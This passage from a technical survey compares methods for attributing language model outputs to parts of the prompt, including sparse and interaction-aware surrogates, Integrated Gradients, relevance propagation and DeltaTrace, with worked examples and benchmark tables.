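Three sentences have only eight subsets, so no sampling is needed. With equal weights and no penalty, the best linear fit has an intercept of −3.975 and coefficients of 2.5 for A, 2.05 for B and 0.2 for C. The coefficients are the Banzhaf values that TokenSHAP's formula gives when every subset is tested.

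| Sentences present | True score | Linear fit | Linear fit with an A-and-B term |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −5.0 | −3.975 | −4.9 |
| A | −0.5 | −1.475 | −0.55 |
| B | −1.0 | −1.925 | −1.0 |
| C | −4.6 | −3.775 | −4.7 |
| A and B | −0.3 | 0.575 | −0.35 |
| A and C | −0.4 | −1.275 | −0.35 |
| B and C | −0.8 | −1.725 | −0.8 |
| A, B and C | −0.2 | 0.775 | −0.15 |

The linear fit predicts a log-probability of +0.775 for the full prompt, which is impossible because it would mean a probability of 217%. All eight predictions are wrong by at least 0.8 nats. Even so, the fit has an R² of 0.75, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

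Fitting the logit of the response's probability, log[p/(1 − p)], prevents impossible predictions, because any logit corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficients become 3.51, 2.56 and 0.37, and the predicted probability for the full prompt is 0.92, compared with the true 0.82. But the redundancy still causes errors. This surrogate predicts that removing A alone would lower the probability to 0.25, when it actually falls only to 0.45.

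A better fit needs an interaction term, which applies only when A and B are both present:

v ≈ −4.9 + 4.35 A + 3.9 B + 0.2 C − 3.7 (A and B)

Every prediction is now within 0.1 nats. The interaction term of −3.7 cancels most of what the second of the two sentences would otherwise add. Unlike Shapley values, interaction terms also distinguish redundant evidence from evidence that works only in combination. The term is +4 for the two passages about Alice's and Charlie's heights, which raise the score by 4 nats only when both are present. It would be −4 if either passage alone raised the score by 4 nats and having both added nothing more.

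### ContextCite: a sparse linear surrogate

ContextCite keeps the linear form but aims to fit it with few model runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues split the context into sentences and create each ablation by deleting each sentence independently with a probability of one half. They compute the probability of the original response under each ablation and convert it to a logit. They then fit the linear model with LASSO, a regression method with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and weight all ablations equally. To explain one statement in a longer response, they use the probability of that statement given the response so far, so they can use the same set of runs for every statement.

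The penalty matters because there are often fewer ablations than sentences. One example has 98 sentences about Antarctica and only 32 ablations, so infinitely many linear models would fit the data perfectly. LASSO favours those with few nonzero coefficients, which is reasonable if the response depends on few sentences. To test that assumption, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. In news summaries and answers based on Wikipedia articles, the number of relevant sentences was usually small, even in long contexts. Theory then suggests that the number of ablations needed should grow in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

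The main benchmark used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, which covered questions about a Wikipedia article (TyDi QA), questions that require facts from several documents (Hotpot QA), and news summaries (CNN DailyMail). The models were Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One measure was the drop in a statement's log-probability when the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences were deleted. The other was how well the scores ranked random ablations by their effect.

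With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a comparison of sentence meanings. Using up to 256 ablations could improve it further. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out is the best possible method for finding the single sentence whose deletion matters most, so ContextCite's advantage there is that it can use fewer model runs. Leave-one-out needs a run for each sentence, and TyDi QA contexts average 166 sentences. For the news articles, which average 32 sentences, the two methods need about the same number of runs.

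ContextCite ranked ablation effects less accurately when the sources were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a response depends on many words, or because words depend on one another too strongly for a linear model. Whole sentences can also depend on one another. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco.", deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

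Logits also magnify tiny differences when a response is short and the model is nearly certain of it. Raising p from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 to the logit but less than 0.001 to the log-probability, so a large coefficient can reflect a change that no reader would notice. For a long response, p is so small that the logit is almost the same as the log-probability.

### MExGen: long prompts and hidden probabilities

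ContextCite needs the probability of the original response. When that probability is unavailable, MExGen, the framework in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, measures how similar new responses are to the original, as TokenSHAP does. Its measures include the similarity of the two texts' embeddings, BERTScore (which compares the texts using BERT's internal vectors), and the probability that a separate model would produce the original response from the new one. Another measure uses a model trained on logical inference to check whether one response implies the other.

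MExGen limits the number of model runs by starting with large units and splitting only some of them. It can score paragraphs or sentences, then divide the few that matter most into phrases or words and leave the rest whole. For example, suppose a document has 40 sentences of 25 words each, and the method needs ten runs per unit. Scoring all 1,000 words would take 10,000 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 400. Splitting the top three into words leaves 37 sentences and 75 words to score in the next round, which takes another 1,120 runs, for a total of 1,520. However, a sentence with a redundant copy elsewhere may score low in the first round and never be split.

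MExGen's version of LIME, C-LIME, sets the number of runs to a multiple of the number of units, whereas LIME typically uses thousands of runs whatever the length of the prompt. C-LIME also changes only a few units at a time, to keep the altered prompts close to the original. MExGen can instead use leave-one-out or L-SHAP, a Shapley calculation restricted to neighbouring units.

The automated tests removed units in order, highest-scoring first, until 20% of the tokens were gone, and measured how much the output score fell along the way. Larger numbers in the table are better, but they are comparable only within a row because the models and scores differ between rows. The comparison method, PartitionSHAP, groups tokens into clusters and is the default for text in the SHAP software.

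| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD answers, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

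C-LIME was best or tied for best in four of the five rows. But leave-one-out, which fits no surrogate, also beat PartitionSHAP in three of them. Much of the improvement in those rows may come from splitting the text along grammatical lines and scoring it in stages.

For DistilBART's summaries, explanations based on the model's own log-probabilities performed best across different test scores, and BERTScore was the closest substitute when log-probabilities were unavailable. In an online survey, however, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company judged the BERTScore explanations to be more faithful than those based on log-probabilities. They also preferred C-LIME to L-SHAP, but showed no significant preference between sentence-level explanations and those that also highlighted phrases. The participants could see only the text, the summary and the highlights, so their judgements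 show which explanations looked right to them.

### Finding interactions with SPEX

Linear surrogates miss combinations such as "never fails" in the review "Her acting never fails to impress". Adding a term for every combination is impractical, because 100 sources have 4,950 pairs and about 79 million sets of five or fewer. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few important combinations without listing them all.

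They begin by rewriting v with a Fourier transform. For functions of present-or-absent inputs, this is a sum with one coefficient F(T) for each set of sources T. The formula adds F(T) when an even number of the sources in T are present, and subtracts it when the number is odd. The Cassini scores give these coefficients:

| Set T | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
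| F(T) | −1.6 | −1.25 | −1.025 | −0.1 | −0.925 | −0.05 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

The coefficient for no sources is the average score. The coefficient of A is −1.25, which the formula adds when A is absent and subtracts when A is present. Including A therefore raises this term by 2.5, which is A's coefficient in the linear fit. Four of the eight coefficients are small, and dropping them changes no prediction by more than 0.2 nats. The function is therefore sparse (few coefficients are large) and of low order (the large ones involve at most two sources). Kang and colleagues report the same pattern in larger models.

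SPEX finds the large coefficients by choosing its ablations according to a code instead of at random:

1. It picks the ablations so that the coefficients fall into groups, and the model's outputs reveal only the sum for each group. Because large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one.
2. It repeats the ablations with certain sources switched from present to absent or the reverse. This flips the sign of a coefficient if an odd number of the switched sources belong to its set.
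3. It reads the pattern of signs as a message in an error-correcting code, of the kind that engineers use to send data over noisy channels. The decoded message identifies the set, even though the small coefficients in the group add noise.
4. It subtracts the coefficients found so far and searches the groups again.

In the main experiments, this took 21,504 runs for a prompt of 12 to 36 sources and 43,008 for one of about 1,000 to 2,000 sources. The next table compares the methods' R² on held-out random ablations. The experiments used a small classifier for the film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B for the two question-answering datasets. The all-pairs column gives the R² of a regression with a term for every pair of sources, which was too slow for long prompts.

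| Dataset and number of sources | LIME | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, 512–1,013 words | 0.61 | – | 0.73 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.43 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

Interactions matter, but pairs account for most of the improvement where both methods could run. The low figures for LIME also qualify ContextCite's finding that linear surrogates are often faithful. Both studies used HotpotQA, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores ranked sources and ablations correctly, which is easier than predicting the size of each effect. They also used larger models and explained one sentence of the response at a time.

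In one case study, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini was asked whether it was true that "You should not pull the lever", and it wrongly answered "False" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both mentions of "trolley", which Kang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model was responding to the original puzzle. That interpretation is plausible, but the coefficient shows only that these words together favoured the wrong answer.

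Llama-3.2-3B was also usually wrong, and SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, which is about the strain of pulling the lever without stretching. Removing that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This is better evidence because a change based on the explanation had the expected effect.

### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for most uses of a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical. In a hierarchical pattern, a set with a large coefficient usually contains smaller sets that also have large coefficients. The Cassini coefficients fit this pattern, since A and B matter individually as well as together.

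ProxySPEX draws random ablations and fits gradient-boosted trees to the scores. A decision tree predicts by checking a series of yes-or-no conditions. For the Cassini prompt, a tree could first check whether A is present and, if so, predict −0.35. If not, it could check whether B is present and predict −0.9 if it is or −4.8 if it isn't. These two checks predict all eight scores to within 0.2 nats. Boosting adds more trees, each correcting the remaining errors. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. In two tasks, about 200 coefficients predicted the scores as well as the full set.

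Across four datasets with prompts of 60 to 512 sources, ProxySPEX reconstructed the model's outputs about 15% to 25% more faithfully than a sparse linear fit. It used about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for a prompt of 100 sources. With the same number of runs, SPEX was often worse than the linear fit, so its advantage in the earlier study depended on a very large number of runs. ProxySPEX also reached the same accuracy as SPEX in about a third of the total time for a small text classifier and a fifth for a model that matches images with captions.

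Butler and colleagues checked the hierarchy assumption on 20 examples each from those two models. More than 80% of the smaller sets they looked for also had coefficients among the largest. Neither model generates text, but there is some reason to expect the same pattern when a language model combines facts. If two passages raise the score by 4 nats only when both are present, each passage has a Fourier coefficient of −1 and the pair has one of +1, so the hierarchy holds. The assumption fails if two words exactly reverse each other's effect, because the pair has a large coefficient but the individual words have none. In simulations, the trees did worse on sparse functions that lacked a hierarchy.

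### A surrogate trained once for a closed model

All these methods fit a new surrogate for every prompt. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) instead train one surrogate for a particular language model and reuse it across prompts. Their method, ESCI, needs only the text the model returns.

ESCI first trains a network on the language model's prompts and responses, representing each sentence as an embedding. The network gives each prompt-response pair an energy score, which should be low when the two belong together and high when they are mismatched. Many of the mismatched pairs combine part of one prompt with part of another prompt's response, which prevents the network from using the general topic alone. A second network then learns to select prompt sentences so that the selected ones have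 low energy with a chosen response sentence and the remaining ones have high energy. After training, this second network can score a new prompt without querying the language model.

Rezaee and colleagues tested faithfulness on biographies that a model had written from lists of facts. They prompted the model again, once with only the facts a method had selected and once with only the others, and measured how strongly each new text implied the original sentence. A faithful method should produce a large gap between the two results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.108 for ESCI, 0.131 for a version of LIME that also used only text, 0.060 for matching similar strings of characters, and −0.244 for random selection. When they measured log-probability instead, the gap was 0.725 for string matching and only 0.124 for ESCI. String matching is unusually strong in this task because the model largely restates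 the facts it receives.

Training ESCI took 20,000 queries. Rezaee and colleagues calculate that ESCI needs fewer total queries than LIME after 20 prompts, assuming LIME uses 1,000 queries per prompt. But their prompts average about 15 sentences, so with C-LIME's ten runs per unit, each prompt would take 150 queries, and ESCI would need fewer in total only after about 133 prompts. Leave-one-out would take 16 queries per prompt, which raises the threshold to 1,250 prompts.

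A more basic weakness is that ESCI does not ablate the prompt it explains. It learns which prompt sentences tend to go with which response sentences, so it could give a high score to a relevant sentence that the model did not use for this response. An optional training step does query the model with shortened prompts, but the final scores are predictions from past cases. Rezaee and colleagues therefore describe their attributions as observational, not causal. ESCI may be useful for screening many prompts, with ablations used to check the important ones.

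### When the formula has the wrong shape

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) argues that additive surrogates are the wrong kind of model for transformers, the architecture behind most language models. An additive model gives every token a weight, which may depend on the token's position, and adds up the weights. The paper proves that a single-layer transformer cannot represent such a model, apart from trivial cases such as an output that never changes.

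The proof uses a text that repeats one token. Attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' vectors, and averaging identical vectors gives the same vector however many there are. The transformer therefore gives the same output for "good" and "good good", whereas an additive model would count the word twice.

Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token a value v and an importance s. The output is the average of the values, weighted by importance:

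F = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose "superb" has a value of 4, "dull" has −2, a neutral word has 0, and all three have the same importance. Adding the neutral word to "superb" lowers the output from 4 to 2, but adding it to "dull" raises the output from −2 to −1, so no single additive weight could describe both effects.

SLALOM models classifiers, but its form also fits the Cassini scores. If the question has a value of −5 and a weight exp(s) of 1, and the three sentences each have a value of 0 and weights of 9 for A, 4 for B and 0.087 for C, the prediction is −5 divided by the sum of 1 and the weights of the sentences present. It is −0.5 with A alone, −1.0 with B alone and −0.36 with both, and all eight predictions are within 0.2 nats of the true scores. The formula needs no separate interaction term because a weighted average levels off as evidence accumulates.

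A linear surrogate only has to approximate the ablations of one prompt, and it can do this well if the important sources do not overlap. If they do overlap, a proof by Leemann and colleagues gives good reason to expect errors. They conclude that additive explanations cannot describe transformers with high accuracy, but their proof leaves out the information about word order that real models use, and it only rules out an exact match over texts of every length.

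### Too few samples, or samples from too far away

Random ablations may fail to reveal redundancy. Suppose five sentences each state the answer and any one of them is enough, like the five planted instructions in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. If each sentence has an even chance of deletion, all five are deleted together in only one ablation out of 32 on average. There is a 36% chance that a set of 32 ablations never includes this case, and the surrogate would then show no effect for any of the five. Even with unlimited ablations, each sentence's coefficient would be only a sixteenth of the five sentences' joint effect, because deleting one changes the output only when the other four are also missing. If deleting all five lowers the answer's log probability by 8 nats, each sentence gets a coefficient of 0.5.

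Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear surrogates to fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking the surrogate's predictions on a few ablations not used to fit it. This is worth doing, but a few random ablations would probably also miss the rare case where every source containing the answer is removed. A more direct check is to delete all the sentences that state the answer and rescore the response.

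The choice of ablations also determines how large a neighbourhood the surrogate describes. The next table shows the same linear model fitted, with equal weights, to three selections from the eight Cassini scores.

| Ablations used in the fit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one sentence removed | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| At most two sentences removed | 1.99 | 1.54 | −0.31 |
| All eight subsets | 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.2 |

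The smallest neighbourhood reproduces the leave-one-out scores, and the largest gives the Banzhaf values. In the intermediate neighbourhood, C has a negative coefficient, although adding C always raises the score. This neighbourhood excludes the empty prompt, so the only example that lacks both A and B is C alone, and the linear model fits that example's low score by lowering C's coefficient. Adding the A-and-B term to the linear model and refitting it on the same seven ablations changes C's coefficient to 0.13. A negative coefficient may therefore come from the formula and the sample, even when every run of the model is accurate.

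C-LIME samples close to the full prompt, so it describes small edits well but tends to give redundant sources low scores. ContextCite samples much further from the full prompt. With 98 sentences, its ablations usually keep between 39 and 59, so the full prompt that produced the response lies well outside the range of the sample. This matters little if the response depends on only two or three sentences, because the random ablations include every combination of keeping and removing them. If the response depends on many sentences at once, the coefficients mainly describe how the model behaves with half of its context missing.

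## Can gradients and attention replace repeated runs of the model?

Fitting a surrogate or estimating Shapley values can take dozens to tens of thousands of model runs for one response. An analyst who has the model's weights can instead use gradients and attention weights, which take less computation. A backward pass works through the model's calculations in reverse and gives the gradient, which contains the slope of one chosen output number with respect to every input number, so one pass covers every token in the prompt. Attention weights take even less computation, because the model already calculates them in every run.

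Methods based on gradients or attention can rank the parts of a prompt well, in some tests better than masking the parts one at a time. But gradients and attention weights don't measure the effect of removing a part, and most of these methods are attempts to approximate that effect more closely.

### The slope at a single point

The simplest method, gradient × input, multiplies each number in a token's embedding by the slope for that number and adds up the products:

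Aᵢ = Σₖ eᵢₖ × ∂f/∂eᵢₖ

Here f is the score, and eᵢₖ is the k-th number in the embedding of token i. If f were linear, Aᵢ would exactly equal the drop in the score from replacing the token's embedding with zeros.

Language models are not linear, so the error can be large. Suppose the score of a response rises from −5 nats towards 0 as the amount of evidence x in the prompt grows, following f(x) = −5e^(−x). At x = 4, the score is −0.09. Removing the evidence lowers it to −5, a fall of 4.91 nats. But the slope at x = 4 is only 0.092, so gradient × input gives 4 × 0.092, or about 0.37 nats. The score is already so close to 0 that a small change in the evidence barely affects it, even though the evidence is what raised it.

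### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole line from a baseline x′ to the real input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The fraction α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 4 is 1.227, and multiplying it by 4 gives the full 4.91 nats. Adding up the slopes of a smooth function along a line recovers its total change, so the attributions satisfy completeness, Σ Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

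Integrated Gradients also treats redundant evidence differently from leave-one-out. If two sentences each supply 4 units of the same evidence, leave-one-out gives each only 0.09 nats, the drop in score when that sentence is removed. Integrated Gradients gives each sentence 2.5 because it increases both together from the baseline. In this case, these scores equal the Shapley values.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. In the one-sentence example, a sum that uses the slope at the end of each step gives 4.43 nats with 20 steps, which is 10% too low, and 4.86 nats with 200 steps, which is 1% too low. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass. For a prompt of 200 tokens, 200 steps take more computation than leave-one-out, so the method saves computation only when the prompt is long or a few steps are enough.

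### When the model switches experts along the line

Nguyen traced the large completeness error on a mixture-of-experts model to the router, the part that picks the experts for each token and weights their outputs. As the input moves along the line from the baseline, the router can suddenly replace one expert with another. If the switch raises the score by 2 nats, the slopes just before and after it don't include that jump, so the sum misses those 2 nats however many steps it uses.

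To test this explanation, Nguyen froze the experts at those the router had picked for the real prompt and let only their relative weights vary. The median error over 60 questions then fell steadily, from 37% at 50 steps to 17% at 200. When the choice of experts was recomputed at every point, the median error had been 56% at 20 steps, 121% at 50 and 47% at 200. Freezing reduced the error on all 60 questions at 50 steps and on 57 at 200. The same code was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model, so a programming mistake is unlikely.

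This is strong evidence that routing causes most of the error. But freezing the routing also changes the function being explained. With the experts fixed to those used for the real prompt, the model would score the blank baseline differently than it normally does, so the smaller error was measured on a slightly artificial model. In smaller trials on Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, freezing again changed the error substantially but did not make it low.

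An incomplete attribution can still give a useful ranking. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, with routing recomputed, the output fell faster than with random orders for 91% of the generated tokens. When Nguyen restored tokens in that order, the ranking beat random orders for 78%. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with how well the ranking did (−0.26 and −0.22). However, beating a random order is a weak test. The chat template's formatting markers also received 36% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. Much of this went to the marker that opens the sequence, which acts as an attention sink, a position that attracts a lot of attention without having any content.

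### One backward pass with Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, return to the slope at the real input and change what it measures. Just before choosing a token, the model has a final hidden state, a vector that it converts into logits. Their methods pick a direction in which this vector could move, and score each input token by how far a tiny change to its embedding could push the vector that way:

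- **Semantic Scope** uses the direction that raises the logit of one chosen token.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small movement changes the whole predicted distribution the most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction that lengthens the vector, which makes the distribution more sharply peaked.

Each method needs one backward pass. Fisher Scope uses the curvature of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution and the changed one, because the slope gives no information. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its slope there is always zero. The part of the curvature that links the hidden state to the distribution has an exact formula in terms of the predicted probabilities, so computing it requires no further runs of the model.

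Fisher Scope suits outputs with several good alternatives. When a Llama model translated Dante's *Inferno*, Fisher Scope traced the word "world" to the Italian "mondo". For a phrase with no word-for-word equivalent, the model's prediction of the first word was uncertain, and Fisher Scope spread the credit over several words of the Italian phrase. Explaining a single logit would have required an arbitrary choice among the possible wordings.

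Liu and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and on translating German into English. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct token. The table shows this fall for four of the twelve combinations of model and task. Larger falls are better.

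| Model and task | Random | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, last word | 0.26 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, last word | 0.35 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.77 |
| Gemma-3 1B, last word | 0.42 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 1.67 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | 0.18 | 1.17 | 1.34 | 1.20 |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, the best Scope did significantly better than the best of the older methods. It did worse than Integrated Gradients on translation with Gemma-3 4B, and the remaining comparison was inconclusive. The comparison favors the Scopes, since it compares the best of three with the best of only two older gradient methods. Most of the gains are also small next to the difference between any gradient method and random choice. Perhaps more usefully, despite the saturation problem, a plain slope picks out important tokens about as well as a 20-step Integrated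 Gradients calculation, and sometimes much better.

The Scopes measure only the size of an influence, so they cannot distinguish words that support an output from words that oppose it. Liu and colleagues also did not compare the Scopes with ablation-based methods.

### Adding curvature with HETA

Another response to saturation is to include the second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope itself changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score the influence of token i on a generated token as

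Aᵢ = Mᵢ (βSᵢ + γIᵢ)

Mᵢ is the token's share of the attention flowing to the position that makes the prediction, with larger vectors counting for more. Sᵢ is the total size of the second derivatives involving the token. Iᵢ is the change in the predicted distribution when the token is masked, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weights β and γ both default to 0.5.

Adding curvature to the slope reduces the error caused by saturation but does not eliminate it. For the function −5e^(−x) at x = 4, the slope alone predicts that removing the evidence (setting x to 0) lowers the output by 0.37 nats. Slope and curvature together predict a fall of 1.10, still far below the true 4.91.

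Pramanik and colleagues motivate their method with the function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2). At x₁ = x₂ = 0, its output and slope are both zero, although raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. Integrated Gradients also gives zero if the baseline is −1 for both inputs. That is correct for what Integrated Gradients measures, because it divides the change in output from the baseline among the inputs, and here the output doesn't change. The second derivative is zero as well, so the curvature term would also miss the influence of x₁.

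The masking term Iᵢ can detect such effects, but it requires one extra run of the model per token, and gradient methods are meant to avoid those runs. The reported time of 455 seconds for 1,000 examples of 512 tokens on a 6-billion-parameter model seems far too short to include them.

HETA had the best results in every main comparison, often by a factor of four or more, but at least one set of figures cannot be right as described. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 prompts that each join an irrelevant story to a passage containing the answer. They scored each method by the share of attribution on the passage's important words minus the share on the story. Since the shares add up to 1, this score cannot exceed 1, yet they report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the results are weak evidence that second derivatives are worth computing.

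### Passing relevance backwards with AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and hands it back through the model one operation at a time, like a bill that each layer divides among its inputs. Fixed rules for each kind of operation take the place of derivatives. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for the parts of a transformer that older versions handled badly. The main rules are:

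- **Sums:** each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. If a unit's value of 5 is the sum of 4, 3 and −2, and the unit has a relevance of 10, its inputs get 8, 6 and −4.
- **Functions of one number:** the input receives all of the output's relevance.
- **Products:** the two factors receive half each. In attention, this splits relevance between the attention weights and the vectors that they multiply.
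- **Softmax:** input i, with value xᵢ and output probability sᵢ, receives xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where the R values are the relevances of the outputs. The subtraction is there because raising one probability lowers the others.

The second rule avoids much of the saturation problem. For a function that is zero at zero, passing all the relevance back amounts to using the slope of the straight line from zero to the actual value, and this line does not flatten where the curve does. But softmax gives equal, nonzero probabilities even when all its inputs are zero, so in their softmax rule Achtibat and colleagues let a constant term absorb some of the relevance. The token scores therefore need not add up to the output.

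The whole calculation takes about as much compute as one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues report that it explains models such as Llama 2 and Mixtral more faithfully than existing methods do, including those that run the model repeatedly.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an awkward consequence of the rule for products by multiplying 2, 3 and 4. The table shows how the rule divides the relevance of the product, 24, among the three numbers, next to the leave-one-out scores for setting each number to zero.

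| Calculation | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two calculations always give the same output, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could justify the different scores. You et al. confirmed the problem in a small network with linear attention, a variant without softmax whose products can be grouped in either order. The softmax in ordinary attention prevents this regrouping, so the example shows that the rule is arbitrary but not how large the resulting errors are in a standard language model.

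They also compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, an older and simpler version that treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the vectors they multiply. On BERT classifiers for film reviews, CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out. Treating the attention weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. AttnLRP does better in tests that remove or restore many tokens in turn. Both findings can be correct, because leave-one-out gives redundant words low scores that such tests do not reward.

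*Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers also give no relevance to positional encoding, the information about each token's position, and so lose part of the total relevance.

### DeltaTrace: slopes between two real runs

In DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues replace derivatives with slopes measured between two actual runs of the model. The method works as follows:

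1. Run the model on the original prompt and the fixed response, recording the score.
2. Replace every source token with the end-of-sequence token, keep the response, and run the model again. The difference between the two scores is the amount to divide.
3. Go backwards through the model. At each operation, use the values from both runs to express the change in its output as a weighted sum of the changes in its inputs. For a function of one number, the weight is the secant slope, the change in output divided by the change in input.
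4. Chain these weights together back to the embeddings, just as an ordinary backward pass chains derivatives.
5. Multiply each embedding's change by its combined weight and add up the results for each token.

The saturating function's secant slope between 0 and 4 is 4.91/4, or 1.227. Integrated Gradients needs many steps to estimate this average slope.

Masking can change both an attention weight and the value it multiplies. Suppose the weight falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and the value from 5 to 1. Their product then falls from 3.0 to 0.2, a difference of 2.8. Measured from the masked run, the change in the value alone accounts for 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the change in the weight alone for 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The other 1.6 arises only because both changed. DeltaTrace splits this remainder equally, so the value gets 1.6 in total and the weight gets 1.2. This is the same as multiplying each change by the average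 of the other factor over the two runs.

For softmax, Liang and colleagues use the logarithmic mean of each probability, which is its change divided by the change in its logarithm. The weighted changes in the logits then reproduce the changes in the probabilities exactly.

No step loses or adds anything, so the attributions are complete, and an analyst can sum them over sentences or documents. But the division still depends on how the model groups its operations. If the masked run sets all three numbers in the product 2 × 3 × 4 to zero, DeltaTrace's rule also gives 6, 6 and 12 for (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 for 2 × (3 × 4). The Shapley values would be 8 each, so an equal split at every operation does not always give a fair split among the original inputs.

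Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples with Qwen3-8B. One of their measures, RISE, masks the highest-ranked tokens in turn and takes the area under the curve of the response's score, so lower is better. DeltaTrace had the lowest average RISE of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. The table shows three of those 10 tasks and the three where it did not have the lowest average. FlashTrace follows importance recursively through long responses, and "separate masks" measures the effect of each mask by itself.

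| Task | DeltaTrace | FlashTrace | AttnLRP | Separate masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.0275 | 0.0331 | 0.1548 | 0.1333 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.0703 | 0.1281 | 0.2857 | 0.2489 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.2321 | 0.3487 | 0.3684 | 0.3802 |
| Retrieving two keys | 0.0723 | 0.0682 | 0.1955 | 0.0945 |
| Retrieving four keys | 0.1448 | 0.1134 | 0.2628 | 0.2389 |
| Retrieving eight keys | 0.4286 | 0.3519 | 0.3766 | 0.4986 |

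DeltaTrace beat separate masking on all 13 tasks, even though separate masking intervenes on the model directly and DeltaTrace uses only two runs and a backward calculation. This is probably because RISE masks many tokens together, and masking one token at a time reveals little about tokens that can stand in for one another. DeltaTrace may also benefit because its second run masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that the test uses.

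The tests rank the methods differently on the retrieval tasks, where the model must find the values stored under several keys. With eight keys, DeltaTrace's top 10% of tokens included 13.6% of the tokens in the sentences that hold the answers, compared with 7.7% for FlashTrace and 7.6% for AttnLRP, but FlashTrace and AttnLRP both beat DeltaTrace on RISE. On HotpotQA, AttnLRP selected every supporting sentence in 87.5% of cases and DeltaTrace in 85.4%, a difference of one example out of 48. These recovery figures measure corroborative rather than contributive attribution.

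On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with a recurrent memory, DeltaTrace had a lower RISE score than FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks. The two methods took about the same time on 16 examples with Qwen3-8B.

### Attention weights as an explanation

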